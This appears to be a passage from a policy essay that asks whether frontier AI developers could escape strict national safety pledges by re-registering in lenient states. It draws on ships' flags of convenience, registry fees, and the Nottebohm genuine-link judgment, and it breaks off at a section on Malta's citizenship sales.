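# Flags of Convenience, the Genuine-Link Requirement and Whether AI Developers Could Choose a Lenient Home State

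## Why a developer's home state matters for national AI pledges

Every merchant ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, called the flag state. Under international law, the flag state is responsible for the ship's safety and the treatment of its crew, wherever the ship is. Some states keep open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships with few or no conditions of nationality or residence, so an owner in Hamburg can pick a flag state that has almost no connection to the ship. Critics call this a flag of convenience when the owner chose it for low cost or light rules. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but no treaty in force defines the link, and owners still choose their flag states. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, revisits the subject because of the recent growth of the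 shadow fleet, the mostly old tankers whose operators evade sanctions, safety rules or insurance requirements.

Companies, like ships, have home states that their owners can change. This matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because one proposal for governing them is that each state make a public pledge about "its own" developers. Suppose one state pledges that its developers will let outside experts test every large model before release, and another pledges to issue some guidance. A developer in the strict state then forms a new parent company in the lenient one and, without moving any staff or computers, announces that it now falls under the lenient pledge. What, if anything, would prevent this switch?

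### Pledge-and-review needs an attribution rule

Such promises follow a pledge-and-review design, in which each state sets its own commitment and the other states review it. The usual model is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated binding emission targets together. The United States never ratified it, and many countries missed their targets by the 2012 deadline, according to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change*. The Paris Agreement instead lets each government write its own target, called a "nationally determined contribution", but requires it to report on progress and submit a new, more ambitious target every five years. That freedom probably brought in more countries, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. Pearls and Irritations' *AI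 needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends a similar mix of voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and reliable measurement for AI.

Every climate pledge relies on an accounting rule. A government's greenhouse gas inventory covers emissions from its own territory. A coal plant in Poland counts in Poland's inventory whoever owns it, and the owner cannot change that by moving the company's registered office to Panama. (Ships on international voyages fit no territory, so the climate treaties had to deal with them separately.) A pledge about AI developers needs a similar attribution rule to determine which state's pledge a developer's activity counts under.

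The choice of that rule is more pressing under pledge-and-review than under a uniform treaty. States write their own commitments, so the commitments differ by design, and a developer can exploit the differences by changing states. It would gain little from moving if every state had the same obligations and enforced them equally. Review is a weak safeguard here because other governments measure each state against its own promise, so a state can pass by keeping a lenient one.

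There are three candidates for the rule, at least in outline:

- **Company rule.** A developer belongs to the state that incorporated it, or to the state from which its managers run it. Incorporation is an entry in a public register, much like a ship's flag, and the owners can change it.
- **Territory rule.** The work counts where staff and computers do it. The attraction is enforcement, since a domestic regulator has direct authority over the firms inside its territory and none outside it, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains in a survey of ways to govern AI models in use.
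- **Market rule.** A model counts wherever people buy or use it. California's AI laws already apply by the location of the user whatever the company's registration, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as reaching providers anywhere if their systems affect the EU market.

Suppose a company is incorporated in Delaware, managed from London, trains its models on computers in Norway and has most of its customers in Japan. The territory rule assigns the training to Norway and the London staff's work to Britain. The market rule assigns the company to Japan. The company rule assigns it to the United States or Britain, depending on whether incorporation or management decides. Only the incorporation version lets the company change the result by filing with a registrar, so that version is the one that resembles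 a ship's flag. The shipping comparison is therefore about the company rule, and the territory and market rules are relevant mainly as possible remedies.

### What companies and governments have pledged so far

Most existing AI safety pledges come from companies. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, developers adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) summarises as joint commitments on safety assessments, capability thresholds, release decisions and risk mitigation. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's report on the plan is headlined *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which suggests that it is not legally binding.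 The most recent pledges are the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, among others, accepted after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, as LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

A pledge made by a company needs no attribution rule to determine which state answers for that company. If OpenAI signs, it has made the promise itself, wherever it keeps its registered office. Company pledges have a related weakness, because a newly formed subsidiary will not have signed them.

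Governments have said less, and only in general terms. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the signatories did not commit to controlling any particular developer.

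The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which Government.nl published, already shows the attribution problem. Nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed it on 9 November 2026. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. The wording leaves open which authority is competent for OpenAI. The natural candidate is an American body, but the United States did not sign and so has promised nothing under the declaration. It could also be the British or French authority, because OpenAI does business in those countries, or the authorities of every signatory state at once.

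*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments would create a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) later reported an understanding from Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side explained how this would work. The reported terms cover incidents and weapons but do not divide companies between the two states. More broadly, all 193 UN member states took part in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first AI forum to include them all. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

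*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends something firmer than national pledges: a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a compute threshold, so that obligations would begin once a training run uses more than a set amount of computation. The threshold determines which models the treaty covers, but the treaty also needs a rule for which state is responsible for them.

So far as the public texts show, then, no agreement in force assigns frontier developers to states, and there is not yet a lenient national pledge for a developer to shop for. The worry is about a design that governments may adopt. It is a worry about very few states, at least to begin with. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the United States as the origin of 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China as the origin of 24.2%. Pledges by those two states would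 have covered almost nine-tenths of the models in that count, provided that the developers stayed theirs. (The count itself presupposes some decision about which country a model comes from.)

### Who has compared AI developers to ships

The comparison with shipping is older than most of these pledges. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, warned that regulation would drive AI into a network of permissive jurisdictions. His main parallel was money laundering. His example was a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, runs everything in a leased data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. He also drew a parallel with shipping, citing Panama and Liberia. Ships are massive and easy to track,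 yet their owners have built a worldwide system for escaping regulation, so he expected digital assets to be even harder to control.

That inference is weaker than it looks. A ship's size was never an obstacle to changing its flag, because the ship does not have to go anywhere. The success of open registries shows that changing registration demands little, but not how easily an owner could move the registered asset itself. Frontier AI also requires more resources than the word "digital" suggests. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent. Nussbaum granted in 2023 that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, and he mostly feared the smaller, less constrained operators who would come after them. His Bermuda company is plausible as a disinformation business, but much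 less so as a frontier developer.

*Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a July 2025 essay from Human Progress, welcomes "flags of convenience" for AI as healthy competition among governments. It argues that the United States registered half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s but registers only 0.57% today, and that licensing AI could similarly drive American developers abroad. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as bases for start-ups, largely because of low taxes, quick incorporation and government support. This is poor evidence that any of the four would offer a frontier developer lighter safety rules. Estonia could hardly do so on its own, because the AI Act applies there as it does in the rest of the European Union.

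The four states have not behaved much like future havens either. The leaders of Singapore and Estonia and the foreign minister of the Emirates signed the September call for control of frontier models, and the UN representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Geneva dialogue. But a state can sign a general appeal and still keep its own rules light.

Two other sources treat relocation as a danger. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), recalls merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, and expects that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move development elsewhere. His remedies include mutual recognition of safety standards and auditable records as a condition of market access. Bengio and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage, "where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules", among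 the problems that are harder for countries to handle without strong international coordination. They add that coordination also has drawbacks, such as limits on sovereignty and slow negotiation.

Developers have used the prospect of relocating as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but treats such claims with some suspicion. A company that wants to avoid new rules has a reason to overstate how easily it could leave.

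Nussbaum, Marwala and the Human Progress essay all argue by analogy, and none of them gives a case of a frontier developer that changed its home state for lighter rules. The closest example is Nussbaum's mention of OpenAI temporarily withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy, but OpenAI didn't change its home state.

### Paper relocation and full relocation

In these writings, "relocation" can mean two things. In a paper relocation, a developer changes its legal home but leaves its staff, management and computers where they were. In a full relocation, it moves its management, staff, computing capacity and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) out of the old home state's reach.

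Changing a ship's flag is almost purely a paper relocation, since the owner, crew and trade route can all stay the same. Marwala's merchants, by contrast, took the cargo to another harbour. OpenAI's warning is also about full relocation, because it concerns where development happens. The Human Progress essay conflates the two, since incorporating online in Estonia is a paper relocation, while the departure of talent and capital, which the essay also predicts, involves moving the resources themselves.

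The old home state loses more if the developer relocates fully than if it relocates only on paper. After a paper relocation, the people and machines are still on its territory, so it can still send inspectors or order a data centre to shut down. But if the rule assigns companies to states by place of incorporation, the developer counts under the new state's pledge, and the old home state no longer has to account for it. The new state does, although the people and machines it would need to inspect are outside its territory. If the rule instead goes by where the managers are, a paper relocation changes nothing. A full relocation also takes away the old home state's direct means of control, leaving it with indirect ones, such as conditions on selling the model in its market.

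Many real arrangements would fall in between. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on the role of computing providers in AI regulation, distinguishes developers that relocate their businesses from those that only move their workloads, running their computing jobs in a foreign data centre. Moving workloads is nearly the reverse of a paper relocation, because the computing moves to another state while the legal home stays the same. It would matter under a territory rule but not under a company rule. A developer could also leave the parent company where it is and have a new foreign subsidiary train the next model, with some staff abroad and most at home. An attribution rule would have to specify whether that subsidiary counts under the parent's pledging state or its own.

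The collapse in the American share of registered shipping shows that shipowners readily change registration when it is cheap and the ship can keep trading as before, but it gives no reason to think that a few thousand researchers, and the power supply for their computers, would move with a company's registered office to Singapore.

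## How ship registries let owners choose a flag state

Changing a ship's registration is cheap, but registration has large legal effects. The main rules are in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for giving ships its nationality, though it also requires a genuine link between the state and the ship.

Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas sails under one flag and, with a few exceptions, only the flag state has jurisdiction over it. If a bulk carrier with a Marshall Islands flag runs down a Portuguese trawler in the mid-Atlantic and kills two fishermen, Portugal can't order the carrier's arrest at sea, even to investigate, because Article 97 reserves that power for the flag state. Only the Marshall Islands or the home country of the officer on watch may prosecute that officer. Portugal may hold an inquiry,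 and the Marshall Islands must hold one. If Portugal believes the Marshall Islands has neglected the ship, it may report the facts to the Marshall Islands, which must then investigate its own conduct.

Article 94 sets out the duties that come with this power. The flag state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. It must keep a register, make sure a qualified surveyor examines each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, check that the officers are competent and the crew large enough, and follow the generally accepted international regulations on safety, labour and pollution. The formal minimum standards are therefore much the same under every flag, and flags differ mostly in how well the state enforces them.

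When a ship enters a foreign port, the flag state's power over it is no longer exclusive, because the port state also has authority over it.

### Registering a Greek-owned bulk carrier

Take a shipping family in Piraeus that buys an eight-year-old bulk carrier, able to carry 82,000 tons of grain or ore, and wants the Marshall Islands flag. (The ship is invented, but the rules and fees below are real.)

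The family first forms a company to own this one ship. Single-ship companies are normal in the trade because they make it hard for someone with a claim against one ship to pursue the rest of the fleet. Forming a company also lets owners get around nationality rules. Liberia, for example, registers seagoing ships of more than 500 net tons wherever they were built, but the owner must be a Liberian citizen or national, according to the legal database i-law. This condition excludes almost nobody, because a Liberian company counts as a national and is easy to get. LISCR, the firm that runs the ship register, also runs the company register, and its services include "shelf companies" that already exist and need only a buyer.

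The company can then apply at any regional office of the registry, including one in Piraeus, and can send the papers by email, according to the Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Vessel Registration and Instrument Recording* (2023). The registry may still refuse. For a ship at least 15 years old, the application must include a recent survey report. A ship more than 20 years old also needs a waiver and, if it gets one, must pass a comprehensive inspection and at least one more in its first year. The family's ship is young enough to avoid these requirements.

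The Marshall Islands also requires nearly every ship to have a certificate from a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and inspects ships against them. The registry accepts only societies that it recognises as meeting the code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the owner chooses among them. Greek owners use ClassNK and Lloyd's Register most, for 891 and 804 ships respectively, according to Elnavi's *Greek-Controlled Fleet Hits All-Time High in 2026 GSCC Annual Survey* (2026). This system lets a small state with few surveyors of its own meet its duty under Article 94, but it also means that the owner pays the ship's main technical inspector.

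The registry's charges depend mainly on the size of the ship. A bulk carrier like this one might measure 44,000 gross tons (a measure of its whole enclosed volume) and 27,000 net tons (roughly the volume of its cargo space). The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Fees for Official Documents and Services* (2025) offers two schedules:

- **Schedule A** costs $2,500 to join. The annual tonnage tax is $0.20 per net ton, or $5,400. A participation fee adds $3,700, the inspection fee $2,500 and a security fee $250, for a total of $11,850 a year.
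- **Schedule B** costs $10,000 to join, but the tonnage tax falls to $0.15 per net ton, or $4,050, and the participation fee to $2,850. The annual total is $9,650.

Schedule B becomes cheaper in the fourth year. An owner who brings in ten ships, none over 15 years old, gets half off the joining fee and recovers the difference in the second year. Documents cost extra, and recording a mortgage, for example, costs $600. Neither schedule is based on profit, so the bill doesn't rise when the owner has a good year. The bill is about what a ship of this size earns in an ordinary day's trading. Fees this low aren't unusual. Singapore charges S$0.20 per net ton, according to *Additional Information*, a fee page from its port authority, the MPA. That would come to S$5,400 for the same ship.

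Crew rules matter more to the owner's budget. Many national registers reserve some posts for citizens. *Know the Ropes When Flagging Your Vessel* (Penninger and Devine, 2015), a comparison of three registries, notes that the Marshall Islands does not restrict the nationality of seafarers. The country does set a minimum number of crew and require officers to hold certificates. The family can keep a Greek captain and hire the rest of the crew in Manila.

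Some years later the family decides to move the ship to Liberia's registry. The Marshall Islands charges $250 for permission to transfer, valid for 90 days, and $500 for a certificate of cancellation. The bank that holds the mortgage has to agree. The owning company must also be acceptable to Liberia, and LISCR offers "re-domiciliation", which lets an existing company change its legal home without dissolving. The classification society then issues new certificates for Liberia, and the owner has the new home port painted on the stern. Ships may not normally change flag during a voyage, but Article 92 makes an exception for a real change of registry.

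Registries try to make the move even cheaper. In 2016 Liberia said it could waive initial certification and mortgage fees, as well as the fees for reissuing safety and security certificates to ships that transfer in, according to Maritime Professional's *Liberian Registry Implements Cost-saving Measures* (2016). The package also included possible extensions of the time between dry-dockings. This concession goes beyond fees, because it affects how often the owner takes the ship out of the water for maintenance.

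### Who runs the large registries

A private company, International Registries, Inc. (IRI), provides the administrative and technical support for the Marshall Islands' ship and company registers, so the family in Piraeus would probably never deal with a civil servant in Majuro, the country's capital. IRI advertises round-the-clock service from 28 offices, and the registry's fee notice lists an address in Reston, Virginia, for questions. Liberia also uses a private company, LISCR, a limited liability company based in Delaware that is the sole manager of the ship and corporate registers on the government's behalf, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026). Panama instead runs its register through a government body, the Panama Maritime Authority.

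A state that contracts out its ship registry is still legally responsible for the ships registered there. If LISCR registers a dangerous ship, Liberia is the flag state and has the duties under Article 94. But the people who decide whether to accept a ship work for a business that also has to attract ships, and they may be thousands of miles from the government that hired it. The company running a register can also change while the flag state stays the same. IRI managed Liberia's register for decades before LISCR took over in 2000.

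### From Prohibition to 44% of the world fleet

Open registration on a large scale began in Panama. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, moved them to the Panamanian flag, partly so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners followed for lower wages and lighter rules, and a Panamanian law of 1925 made foreign registration easier. Before the United States entered the Second World War, its neutrality law barred American-flagged ships from carrying supplies to Britain, so American owners also used the Panamanian flag for that purpose.

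Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, whose associates ran it from the United States. At the time, Greek owners were buying many surplus wartime ships, and oil companies needed tankers. By the late 1960s Liberia had the largest merchant fleet in the world.

The growth alarmed seafarers' unions in the traditional maritime countries, whose members were losing jobs to cheaper crews. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a federation of unions, began a campaign against flags of convenience in 1948 and organised a four-day international boycott of such ships in December 1958. The campaign aimed to return each ship to the flag of its beneficial owner's country, meaning the country of whoever ultimately controls the ship and profits from it. In the meantime, it sought decent pay for crews. The ITF made progress on pay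 through agreements that set minimum wages on thousands of ships, but it did not succeed in returning the ships to their owners' national flags.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now have the three largest ship registries. On 1 January 2026, Liberia's fleet totalled 447 million deadweight tons (the weight that ships can carry), Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together they had about 44% of the world fleet, which totalled just over 2.5 billion tons. The ten largest open registries had 55% of the world fleet in 2025, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) from ISL, a German shipping research institute.

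Greek owners control 397 million deadweight tons of shipping, more than those of any other country, followed by Chinese owners with 377 million and Japanese owners with 243 million. At the start of 2025, only 562 of the 5,124 Greek-owned ships (11%) flew the Greek flag, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). In the Greek industry's own survey in March 2026, which covers a somewhat smaller fleet, 463 of 4,388 ships flew the Greek flag, 1,279 flew Liberia's and 1,061 flew the Marshall Islands'. Over the previous year, the Greek flag had lost 17 Greek-controlled ships while Liberia gained 130. Elnavi attributes this trend to bureaucratic pressure in Greece and more flexible administration abroad.

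Greece is a strong example but not an exceptional one. By carrying capacity, foreign flags covered 89% of the German-owned fleet, 84% of the Japanese-owned fleet, 61% of the Chinese-owned fleet and 70% of the world fleet. These percentages slightly overstate the use of flags of convenience, because UNCTAD counts Hong Kong's flag as foreign for mainland Chinese owners. Owners in some countries hardly use foreign flags, with shares of 12% for Indonesia and 2% for Iran.

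### The owner's choice as a sum of three costs

A simple model captures most of the owner's decision. For each available flag, the owner adds up three annual costs:

*C* = *F* + *S* + *D*

*F* is taxes and registration fees. *S* is the cost of meeting the standards that the flag state actually enforces, including repairs, training and extra crew that the owner would otherwise skip. *D* is the expected cost of ports detaining the ship, insurers charging more or declining to cover it, and customers refusing to hire it. The owner chooses the flag with the lowest *C*.

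This comparison of a strict flag with a lax one uses invented numbers. The strict flag charges $15,000 a year and enforces standards that cost the owner $400,000 to meet. The lax flag charges $10,000 and enforces standards that cost $150,000. Each detention in port costs the owner $300,000 in lost income, repairs and harbour fees. Under the strict flag, the chance of a detention in a given year is 3%, so *D*, the expected yearly cost of detention, is $9,000.

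The lax flag's *D* depends on how ports, insurers and customers respond to it. If ports rarely inspect ships and customers don't ask about flags, the yearly chance of detention might be 10%, which makes *D* $30,000. If ports inspect closely, the chance might rise to 40%, which raises *D* to $120,000. If the insurer also adds $60,000 to the premium and customers pay $600 a day less over 350 working days, a loss of $210,000, *D* rises to $390,000.

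| Annual cost | Strict flag | Lax flag, few checks | Lax flag, close checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and fees (*F*) | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Enforced standards (*S*) | $400,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Delay and refusal (*D*) | $9,000 | $30,000 | $390,000 |
| Total (*C*) | $424,000 | $190,000 | $550,000 |

The lax flag saves the owner $234,000 a year when there are few checks, but costs $126,000 a year more than the strict flag when checks are close. The two flags cost the same when the lax flag's *D* reaches $264,000.

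Fees account for only $5,000 of a gap of more than $200,000, and the real fee schedules above suggest that this is the right order of magnitude. A treaty that made every registry charge the same fees would leave the owner's choice almost unchanged. The choice depends on whether *D* outweighs the saving on *S*, and the flag state only partly controls *D*, because ports, insurers and customers set most of it.

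*D* also varies between owners. A tanker company that works for large oil firms would lose its business if those customers rejected its flag. Someone with a 24-year-old ship, two years from the scrapyard and trading between ports that seldom inspect, has much less to lose and may well find the lax flag cheaper. So one would expect owners to sort themselves, with the worst ships gathering under the flags that ask least. (The model does leave things out. A bank may insist on a particular flag, and some owners simply care about safety or about their own national flag.)

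Owners respond quickly when the charges attached to a flag change. In 2025 the United States planned new port fees that would have applied to ships with the Hong Kong flag. Before the plan took effect, owners moved so many ships that Hong Kong's register lost 13.7% of its tonnage in a year, while Singapore's grew by almost 25%, according to Lloyd's List's *Top 10 flag states 2025* (2025). The United States then suspended the plan for a year. Both flags have excellent inspection records, so these owners were moving to avoid the fees, not to find lower standards.

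### What the registry state gains and risks

A state with an open register earns money by selling its flag to foreign shipowners. The Marshall Islands had 4,254 ships on its register at the start of 2025, on average not much smaller than the family's bulk carrier. If each ship paid between $9,650 and $11,850 a year, the total would be about $40 million to $50 million, or around $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 40,000 inhabitants. This is a rough estimate, and IRI's costs and profit have to come out of it.

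Most of the harm from a substandard ship falls on people outside the state that registers it. If the hull breaks up off Brittany, the oil lands on French beaches. If the owner stops paying wages, the families who go without may be in the Philippines or India. The registry state gets about $10,000 a year for accepting one more doubtful ship and bears almost none of the damage if it sinks. Proper supervision costs the registry money immediately and may drive the owner to a competitor, which requires paying $750 in exit fees. This externality pushes registries towards accepting ships they ought to refuse.

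Reputation gives a registry, at least a large one, a reason to turn away bad ships. Port inspectors pay attention to a flag's record, so a few bad ships raise *D* for every other owner under that flag, and the good customers may leave. Panama seems to have made this calculation. In August 2025 it announced that it would no longer accept tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, after finding that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers above that age accounted for more than 70% of its fleet's detentions since 2023. It was also removing shadow-fleet tankers under pressure from the United States. Its fleet shrank by 1.9% that year, according to Lloyd's List, so it gave up some income.

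A new registry with thirty ships has no such reputation to protect. It can accept old tankers, collect fees for as long as the business lasts and lose little when port authorities come to distrust its flag. According to UNCTAD, some minor flags have grown rapidly recently, reportedly because of the shadow fleet. Few international rules cover how a registry should screen applicants. The IMO's Legal Committee has started work on guidelines for ship registration, partly to deal with fraudulent registries, but UNCTAD describes them as non-mandatory.

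### The case for open registries

Defenders of open registries say that owners come for better service, and that lax enforcement is a side issue. Part of the service is access to capital, since a bank will lend more cheaply if it trusts the register that records its mortgage. IRI says in its marketing that international lenders have confidence in the Marshall Islands' mortgage records. Lenders should also value a provision in the country's law that lets a ship transfer in while still under a foreign mortgage, with no break in the bank's claim.

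The other large saving is on crew wages, which differ enormously between countries. An owner who can hire anywhere will hire where qualified sailors cost less. Norwegian and British seafarers lost jobs to Filipino and Indian ones, for whom the pay is often good by local standards. Hiring this way is compatible with safety, since officers need the same certificates whatever their nationality.

Specialisation helps too. A registry that handles thousands of ships from offices on several continents can answer a captain's urgent question at three in the morning, which a small ministry that registers a dozen ships a year probably can't do.

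The large open registries have better safety records than the phrase "flag of convenience" suggests. The International Chamber of Shipping grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and the treaties they have ratified. The Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had no more than one possible negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The Chamber represents shipowners, who use these flags, so its table is not neutral. Port inspectors have less reason to favour these registries. The Tokyo MOU is a group of port authorities in Asia and the Pacific. In its *Flag performance list 2025*, inspections led to detention 2.7% of the time for the Marshall Islands, 3.5% for Liberia and 4.5% for Panama, compared with 2.4% for Greece and 3.7% for the United Kingdom.

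## From the Nottebohm judgment to the treaty rule on ships

The phrase "genuine link" in the law of ships goes back to the International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case* (1955), which concerned a man's nationality. The judges had to decide when one state must accept a nationality that another state has granted. Three years later, governments put a version of the judges' answer into a treaty on the high seas, and they later included it in Article 91 of UNCLOS.

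### A German merchant with a Liechtenstein passport

Friedrich Nottebohm was born a German national in Hamburg in 1881. In 1905 he moved to Guatemala, where he eventually headed the family firm, Nottebohm Hermanos. According to Thwaites's *The Life and Times of the Genuine Link*, the firm was the country's second-largest coffee producer by the 1930s. He never took Guatemalan nationality. His only connection with Liechtenstein was a brother who had lived there since 1931 and whom he visited a few times.

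On 9 October 1939, just over a month after Germany invaded Poland, Nottebohm applied for Liechtenstein nationality. The law normally required three years' residence but allowed exceptions in special circumstances. He asked for an exception without saying what his circumstances were. He agreed to pay 25,000 Swiss francs to the commune of Mauren, 12,500 to the state and 1,000 a year in tax, and to deposit another 30,000 as security. He took the oath of allegiance on 20 October and so lost his German nationality under German law. A Guatemalan consul put a visa in his new passport in December, and early in 1940 he was back in Guatemala running the firm.

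Guatemala entered the war against Germany in December 1941. In October 1943 its police arrested Nottebohm as an enemy alien. He showed them his Liechtenstein passport, but they handed him over to the United States, which interned him in Texas and North Dakota until January 1946. Latin American governments deported more than 4,000 people under the same wartime programme. While Nottebohm was away, 57 legal proceedings began in Guatemala to take his property without compensation. Guatemala then refused to let him return, so he went to Liechtenstein.

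In December 1951 Liechtenstein sued Guatemala at the International Court of Justice for damages and the return of Nottebohm's property, which it valued at about 6.5 million francs. This was a claim of diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up an injury to one of its nationals as its own case against the state that caused it. Normally only the state of nationality can do this. Guatemala therefore answered, among other things, that it did not have to treat him as a national of Liechtenstein.

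### What the Court decided

The Court accepted that each state decides under its own law who its nationals are. But when a state sues another state on behalf of a national, it relies on that nationality outside its own legal system, where international law determines the effect. Lawyers use the term "opposability" for whether other states must accept the legal effects of a nationality that one state has granted. The Court compared a grant of nationality to a national court's judgment, which is valid at home but does not automatically bind other countries.

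The Court took its test from earlier disputes about people with two nationalities. Arbitrators in those cases had preferred the "real and effective" nationality, the one that matched how the person lived. They considered where he usually lived, where his interests were centred, his family ties, his part in public life, and the attachment to a country that he showed and taught his children. No single factor was decisive, and the weight of each varied from case to case. The Court drew on this practice for its best-known statement, that nationality is a legal bond based on "a social fact of attachment".

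Nottebohm clearly failed the test. He had lived in Guatemala for 34 years, his business was there, and relatives said he hoped to spend his old age there. He had no home or business in Liechtenstein and showed no intention of acquiring either. The Court concluded that he had wanted to replace the nationality of a country at war with that of a neutral one. It held Liechtenstein's claim inadmissible by eleven votes to three.

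Liechtenstein also argued that Guatemala had accepted Nottebohm's new nationality in 1939 and 1940, when its consul issued his visa and its officials changed his entry in the register of foreigners. The Court replied that Guatemala took these steps to control foreigners and relied on Nottebohm's own statements. They did not show Guatemala had accepted that Liechtenstein had any right to protect him.

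The Court held only that Guatemala did not have to accept Nottebohm's nationality as a basis for this claim. It did not declare the nationality void. It declined to decide whether the naturalisation complied with Liechtenstein's law or whether international law limits a state's freedom to grant nationality, and it did not reach the question of whether Guatemala had treated Nottebohm lawfully.

### Why lawyers criticised the test

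The test came from cases about dual nationals, but Nottebohm had only one nationality. When a person has two nationalities, preferring one still leaves a state that can bring the claim. Nottebohm had given up his German nationality and had never been Guatemalan, so once the Court rejected Liechtenstein's claim, no other state could claim for him. The Court used the test to stop a claim, whereas arbitrators, according to Spiro (2019) in *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'*, had used it to allow claims that a second, mostly forgotten nationality would otherwise have blocked.

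Another objection, which Judge Read made in his dissent, is that the judgment splits nationality. Liechtenstein could not protect Nottebohm against Guatemala, yet it would still have had to take him in if Guatemala deported him. Thwaites finds this incoherent and concludes that the genuine link, as a legal doctrine about people, is now a historical footnote. Audrey Macklin reached the same conclusion in a 2017 article on whether to retire *Nottebohm*. The split is hard on the individual, who keeps the duties of nationality but loses one of its main benefits. It is less clearly a contradiction, since states give foreign legal acts effect for some purposes and not for others.

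Sloane (2009), in *Breaking the Genuine Link*, argues that the case was really about abuse of rights, the principle that nobody may use a legal power for an improper end. On this reading, Nottebohm lost because he used Liechtenstein's easy naturalisation to escape the law of war, and the passages on attachment are dicta, remarks that the result did not require. The distinction matters for someone with thin ties to a country but no improper motive, who would fail a genuine-link test but pass an abuse-of-rights test.

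Sloane's reading fits the Court's finding about motive, but it is still a reconstruction, because the majority never named the principle and wrote far more about Nottebohm's ties than about his purpose. Sloane also places the naturalisation just before the invasion of Poland, when it came just after, and his description of Nottebohm as a former Nazi is doubtful. A US embassy memorandum from December 1945, quoted by Thwaites, found no reliable evidence that Nottebohm had been a party member or even a sympathiser. Neither correction defeats Sloane's argument, since someone who wasn't a Nazi could still try to evade enemy-alien status.

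Spiro goes furthest, denying that the genuine link was ever a general rule of international law. He argues that before 1955 the only clear limit custom put on grants of nationality was that a state could not naturalise people against their will. The investment-migration industry's council published Spiro's paper in one of its series, and the industry has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But Sloane and Thwaites, writing in university law journals, also reject the genuine link as a general rule.

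The International Law Commission, the UN's body of independent legal experts, later also declined to adopt the test. Under its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection, a state may protect anyone who acquired its nationality under its own law and in a way not inconsistent with international law. The state does not have to prove a genuine link. The Commission confined *Nottebohm* to its facts, especially the contrast between Nottebohm's slight ties to Liechtenstein and his 34 years in Guatemala. It added that a strict test would leave unprotected millions of people who have moved away from their country of nationality and lost contact with it. It kept a comparison of ties only for cases where a person has two nationalities and one of those states brings a claim against the other.

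### Malta's sale of citizenship

On 29 April 2025 the European Union's highest court condemned Malta's "golden passport" scheme. According to Coudron's *Not yours to sell*, a buyer had to spend at least €1.31 million: €600,000 to the government, €700,000 on a home (or a qualifying lease) and €10,000 to a Maltese charity or similar body. Applicants also needed a period of legal residence. At first sight the judgment seems to revive *Nottebohm*, which also involved a small state, a large payment and a quick passport.

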